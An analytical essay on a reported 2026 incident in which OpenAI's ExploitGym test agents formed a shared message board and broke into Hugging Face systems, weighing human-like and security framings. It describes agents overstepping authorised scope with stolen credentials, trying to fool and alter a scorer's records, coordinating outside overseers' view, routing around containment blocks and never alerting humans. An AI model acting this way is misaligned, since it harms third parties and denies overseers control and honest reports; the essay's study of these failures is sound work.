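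Two long reports came out on 26 August. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, had sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. The other was OpenAI's own technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at the main week of the attack. The company's account is therefore the only one available for most of what happened before and after.

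### From an impossible task to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing this, to find out the most they could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, intending to keep each one isolated from the others and from the internet.

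Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used in the intended way. ExploitGym puts the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. An agent with one of these tasks might keep trying for days. On the evening of 8 July, one such agent wrote in its chain of thought that others might be working on related tasks, and left a request for help in a service they all shared. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

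The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag this way. So hundreds of them began trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The agents wrote that Hugging Face might hold data on the scorer, and about 700 of them took part in the attack that followed.

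The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this was necessary because, as far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI was not using the kind of scorer the agents had inferred, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, probably because something outside had ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

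Some early accounts needed correcting. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records an edit that weakened the wording about an "answer key", and OpenAI's statement that its forthcoming model Astra was not involved. However, OpenAI's technical report adds that on 19 July, agents using a different model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems with material that earlier agents had left behind.

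The two August reports also describe the agents' aim differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while the outside investigators think the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. The agents' own writing supports both accounts, but the second more often.

### Chains of thought as evidence of motive

The transcripts that the investigators read seem to contradict Fortune (2026), which reported two weeks after the attack that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found agents repeatedly describing their actions as unintended, and found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

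This evidence depends on how accurately the chains of thought reflect what led the agents to act. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude could add two numbers by one method and then describe another. But Claude gave that description afterwards, when asked. The agents wrote their chains of thought before they acted, so the text could influence what they did, although it might still leave out a good deal. The agents also wrote openly about cheating, which would be odd in a cover story. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their chains of thought, so training is less likely to have taught them to make that content look respectable.

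The agents' conduct is better evidence, because it often fitted what they had written. Agents that wrote about helping the "collective" also shared discoveries that were of no obvious use for their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could wreck their own runs but from which the others might learn something about the scorer. The scorer they were trying to fool did not exist, so an explanation of what they did has to mention what they took to be true, whether we call that a belief or, as Häggström does, a z-belief.

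The investigators also tried to count the agents' motives. They took 100 agents that had joined the attack in the hour with the most new recruits. An AI model then labelled the reasons in each agent's chain of thought, and an agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
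| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% had the scorer as their main reason and about 30% had solutions or records, though the investigators say the two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

The labels came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to check its labels carefully, that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI let them quote only thirty extracts from chains of thought, so many of the others are paraphrases. I trust the broad finding about the scorer, which the agents' projects confirm, more than any single row of the table.

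None of this is evidence of feeling. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. People write that when they are excited, and a model trained on their writing could produce it in the same circumstances without being excited.

### Patel's civilisations and his critics

At the end of August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay called "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he told the story of the break-in as the history of three civilisations and called two of the leading agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon.

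Patel had plenty of material. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with a much larger budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. It directed hundreds of others and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents set up mailboxes, and after one of them accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically. They used the words HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, though this didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when no other agent replied.

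Some agents also joined experiments that were likely to end their own runs. One asked another whether it would accept "permadeath", a term from video games. The agents and Patel called this sacrifice, but the word usually implies giving up more than several of the volunteers did. They had little of their budget left, or had written that the scorer would fail them anyway. One that still had a large budget wrote that its own "utility" was perhaps already near zero, which made sacrifice "rational".

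The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought that such language could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions, and he feared that it would lead some people to conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. He had made a more general, humanist argument that spring. *Prof. Anil Seth TED Talk* (Kossowska, 2026) quotes him as saying that when we credit machines with minds too easily, "we not only overestimate them - we underestimate ourselves". Dijkstra had the same worry in 1985. The economist Christian Catalini wrote more bluntly that the model "did not want to escape" and that people should look at the race between AI companies instead.

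Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agreed with Seth about the style. He objected to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and wanted something closer to a plane crash report. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) described Patel's version as compelling because people could understand it.

In a reply added to his essay, Patel wrote that if he had met an alien species that behaved like this, he would have called it a civilisation without hesitation. He saw no value in refusing to speak of intention when the behaviour "is impossible to make sense of without these concepts".

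He is right that the agents had intentions, in the thin sense in which a chess program intends to win, since they worked towards a result for days and changed their methods when one failed. Nothing in the record shows excitement, as his critics say. "Civilisation" is also a poor comparison because the main board was busy for about five days, around 95% of the attackers ran on the same model, and nearly all of them were interested in the same thing. They were more like a very large class that has discovered it can pass notes during an exam. That is also a human comparison, but it doesn't suggest that the agents had grand ambitions.

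### Predicting what the agents would do

The strongest defence of human terms is that they help predict what AI agents will do. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues that they do this much better than calling the agents "stochastic parrots". In his examples, agents talked others into sacrificing themselves, cooperated without immediate benefit, formed a hierarchy of planners and workers, and sometimes argued or refused. He says that someone who thinks of the agents as roughly human would expect all of this, while someone who thinks of them as mere programs needs a new theory for each behaviour. He adds that using human terms need not imply anything about consciousness, since people can sensibly say that Hamlet wants justice, although Hamlet is only words on a page.

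But a theory that predicts both cooperation and refusal should also predict how common each will be. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. The investigators quote only one agent that declined outright, which wrote that another agent's uploads were malicious activity and that it should avoid them. The report gives no count of refusals, and some of the agents that stayed out may just have been busy with something else.

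Partial refusals were a little more common. One agent decided not to shut down or delete any of Hugging Face's machines, because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A third vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people), and the agent that had asked dropped the idea, though neither apparently had the same scruples about breaking into the company.

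Describing the agents in human terms would also have led to a wrong prediction. If 1,200 employees knew that their colleagues were breaking into another firm, somebody would probably tell the boss. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, cites the same point from a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who noted that the agents never even sent their makers an "F.Y.I." about the board. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, considered the agents' selflessness one of the two most frightening things about the episode. In a human conspiracy, some members usually look after themselves, which investigators can exploit.

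The agents' training is a better guide to which of them would join. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were more likely to take part. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In one training run, agents had earned rewards for breaking into parts of their surroundings to finish a task, and they did this more often as the run went on. Someone who knew all this could have predicted trouble from persistent agents with impossible tasks and days to spend on them, without deciding how human they were, but OpenAI pieced most of it together only afterwards.

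Neither approach would have picked out the agent that refused. It was probably running on the same model as most of the attackers, so it is unlikely to have had a more honest character. But it had read different messages in a different order, and a model usually chooses its words partly at random. When the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked for the agent's name so that people could honour and remember it. Before honouring it, I would want to know whether it would refuse again if somebody ran it from the same point.

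Human terms were most useful for predicting what an agent would do next. An operator who had read on the board that the agents expected a scorer to check their records could have predicted that they would try to alter those records, and many did try. The operator could not have predicted this from knowing only how the model was trained.

### Responsibility and the word "rogue"

Catalini and Seth feared that a story about scheming agents would let OpenAI off too lightly. Goedecke replies that whether the agents were scheming has no bearing on whether OpenAI is to blame. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face for their summer project, he says, nobody would need to prove that interns are mindless to blame the company.

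That is logically right, and OpenAI can be blamed for plenty in either language. In May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using a shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down, and the next day OpenAI found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the first message on the board that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

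But Goedecke's intern analogy is less useful for thinking about what happens after someone is blamed. A court could fine the interns and the company could dismiss them, so they would bear part of the responsibility. An agent can't bear any, so people who describe agents as employees need to remember that the employer bears all of it.

The word "rogue" makes this harder. Fortune called the event a "rogue AI incident", and Goedecke discusses a popular essay titled "Models Don't Go Rogue". The word is accurate in one respect, since nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. But it also suggests that the agents had been loyal and then broke away, when they were doing the kind of thing that training had rewarded since at least the spring. The word can also be convenient for an institution that failed to supervise someone. When Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, people called Nick Leeson a rogue trader.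 He was dishonest, but the bank had let him both make trades and settle them, so nobody else was checking.

Dry language, free of anthropomorphism, can protect a company too. OpenAI's report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also describes agents that were passing notes in May and had taken over an internal service by the end of June, which makes the confluence sound less unexpected. I think this phrase protects OpenAI's reputation more than calling an agent Alexander does.

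The event can also be read as obedience rather than rebellion, but that reading is incomplete. OpenAI had trained the model to keep going, set it a task and left it running, and it kept going. Many of the agents also took orders from each other, and one wrote that it "should obey" the collective. This reading is a useful corrective to films in which a machine turns on its makers. But the agents had been told to use only the intended flaw, and they discussed that rule at length while looking for ways round it. We would not call an employee obedient for pursuing an objective while ignoring the limits on how to reach it.

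Legal liability is a separate question. According to The Record, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Prosecutors who need to prove intent would have trouble finding a person who had it. On Searle's view that machines have no real motives, the agents had no intent either. A negligence claim would avoid this problem because it concerns the care OpenAI took.

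### Which description leads to better precautions

Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes two extremes in the dispute over the break-in. Some people see the birth of a machine civilisation, while security sceptics see an ordinary failure involving poorly isolated software, exposed credentials, excessive privileges and an irresponsible test. Haldar leans towards the sceptics and calls the break-in more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

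The sceptics' precautions are the most urgent. If the agents had not been able to reach the internet, they could not have attacked anyone outside OpenAI, whatever they wrote to one another. OpenAI now says it will rely on several independent barriers, so that one weak point does not give access to everything.

The events of early July test how far this approach goes on its own. After the outage, OpenAI blocked the route that the agents had used and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which wiped the old message board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. Cutting the power to the stabiliser had been enough to stop MCAS, but this system found a way around the block, which is good evidence that it had a goal, at least in the sense that matters to an engineer. Some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier boards existed, so they may have learnt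 to look for one. Anyone who treats the event only as a security flaw will fix that flaw and be surprised again when agents find another.

Haldar could write this in the style of a crash report, saying that operators should expect repeated attempts by different routes. He would not need the words "giddy" or "civilisation", but he would need some word for what the attempts were aimed at.

Thinking of the agents as rather like people suggests another precaution: giving them someone to tell when they see a problem. One agent that came across the breach wrote "We can notify? No user." Another saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the message board. OpenAI could provide a way to report a broken task or another agent's conduct, and reward agents for using it. This would take little effort to try, but I don't know whether it would work, since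 the agents that mentioned the problem did not look for a way to report it.

The same way of thinking could also encourage people to rely on the agents' consciences, but that has worked poorly so far. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Plainer instructions may do more. OpenAI later tested how readily a model breaks into systems during ExploitGym. The company's own preliminary results show that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. A hundredfold drop would reduce 700 attackers to seven, probably too few to organise much. But a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds then followed it.

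According to CyberScoop's report *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. To check that conclusion, investigators would need to find out which parts of the training produced the behaviour and whether the proposed remedies would remove it. METR has asked for independent investigations of this kind, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says could take weeks or months. The scope that OpenAI and the investigators agreed for this case did not cover these questions.

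Seth's fear about legal rights also applies to precautions. On 20 July and afterwards, OpenAI shut down the agents and locked away the models without having to ask whether it was wronging them. If enough people came to think of ending a run as a death, the next company might hesitate to do the same. That hesitation would be a serious harm if "death" were only a figure of speech, but it would be justified if the agents really could suffer. Goedecke complains that Seth's arguments do not justify calling that possibility "vanishingly unlikely".

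### Evidence about larger dangers

Nobody in this dispute denied that the harm was real. Seth and Catalini criticized OpenAI's security for failing to prevent the break-in, and Patel wrote his essay about the same incident. The agents got in, and Hugging Face's staff shut them out before knowing whose they were, without either side needing a theory of mind.

The sceptics have a stronger case when they warn against treating the event as a rehearsal for the end of the world. The agents were trying to pass a test. In all those days, they neither found a general way to fool the scorer nor discovered that there was nothing to fool. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials, some of them wrote that they would wait until the service recovered. They wrote a great deal about evading automatic checks but very little about deceiving people, even though they were running without the safeguards that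 OpenAI's customers get. A reader commenting on a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating or hiding information can help with that.

That explanation is close to Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in the table had infrastructure or credentials among their reasons for joining the attack, even though they were only taking an exam. Survival is another instrumental goal, and some agents knowingly risked ending their own runs. But Bostrom treats survival only as a means, and an agent that expected to fail anyway and was also working for the board's success could serve its goal by stopping. The episode supports his prediction about resources on a small scale and hardly tests his prediction about survival.

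Like Knight Capital's losses, the attack also counts against Searle's claim about misuse, since OpenAI was not using its agents to harm Hugging Face. A sceptic can still answer that breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than threatening humanity. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and their numbers fell sharply when their runs ended.

The Planned Obsolescence post, written by one of the investigators, calls the event "a major warning shot" and says that it might be the last one we get. That is a personal opinion about future systems, and the transcripts cannot confirm it. Researchers could test by experiment whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, but this was outside the investigation's scope, and OpenAI has since deactivated the main model and restricted access to it.
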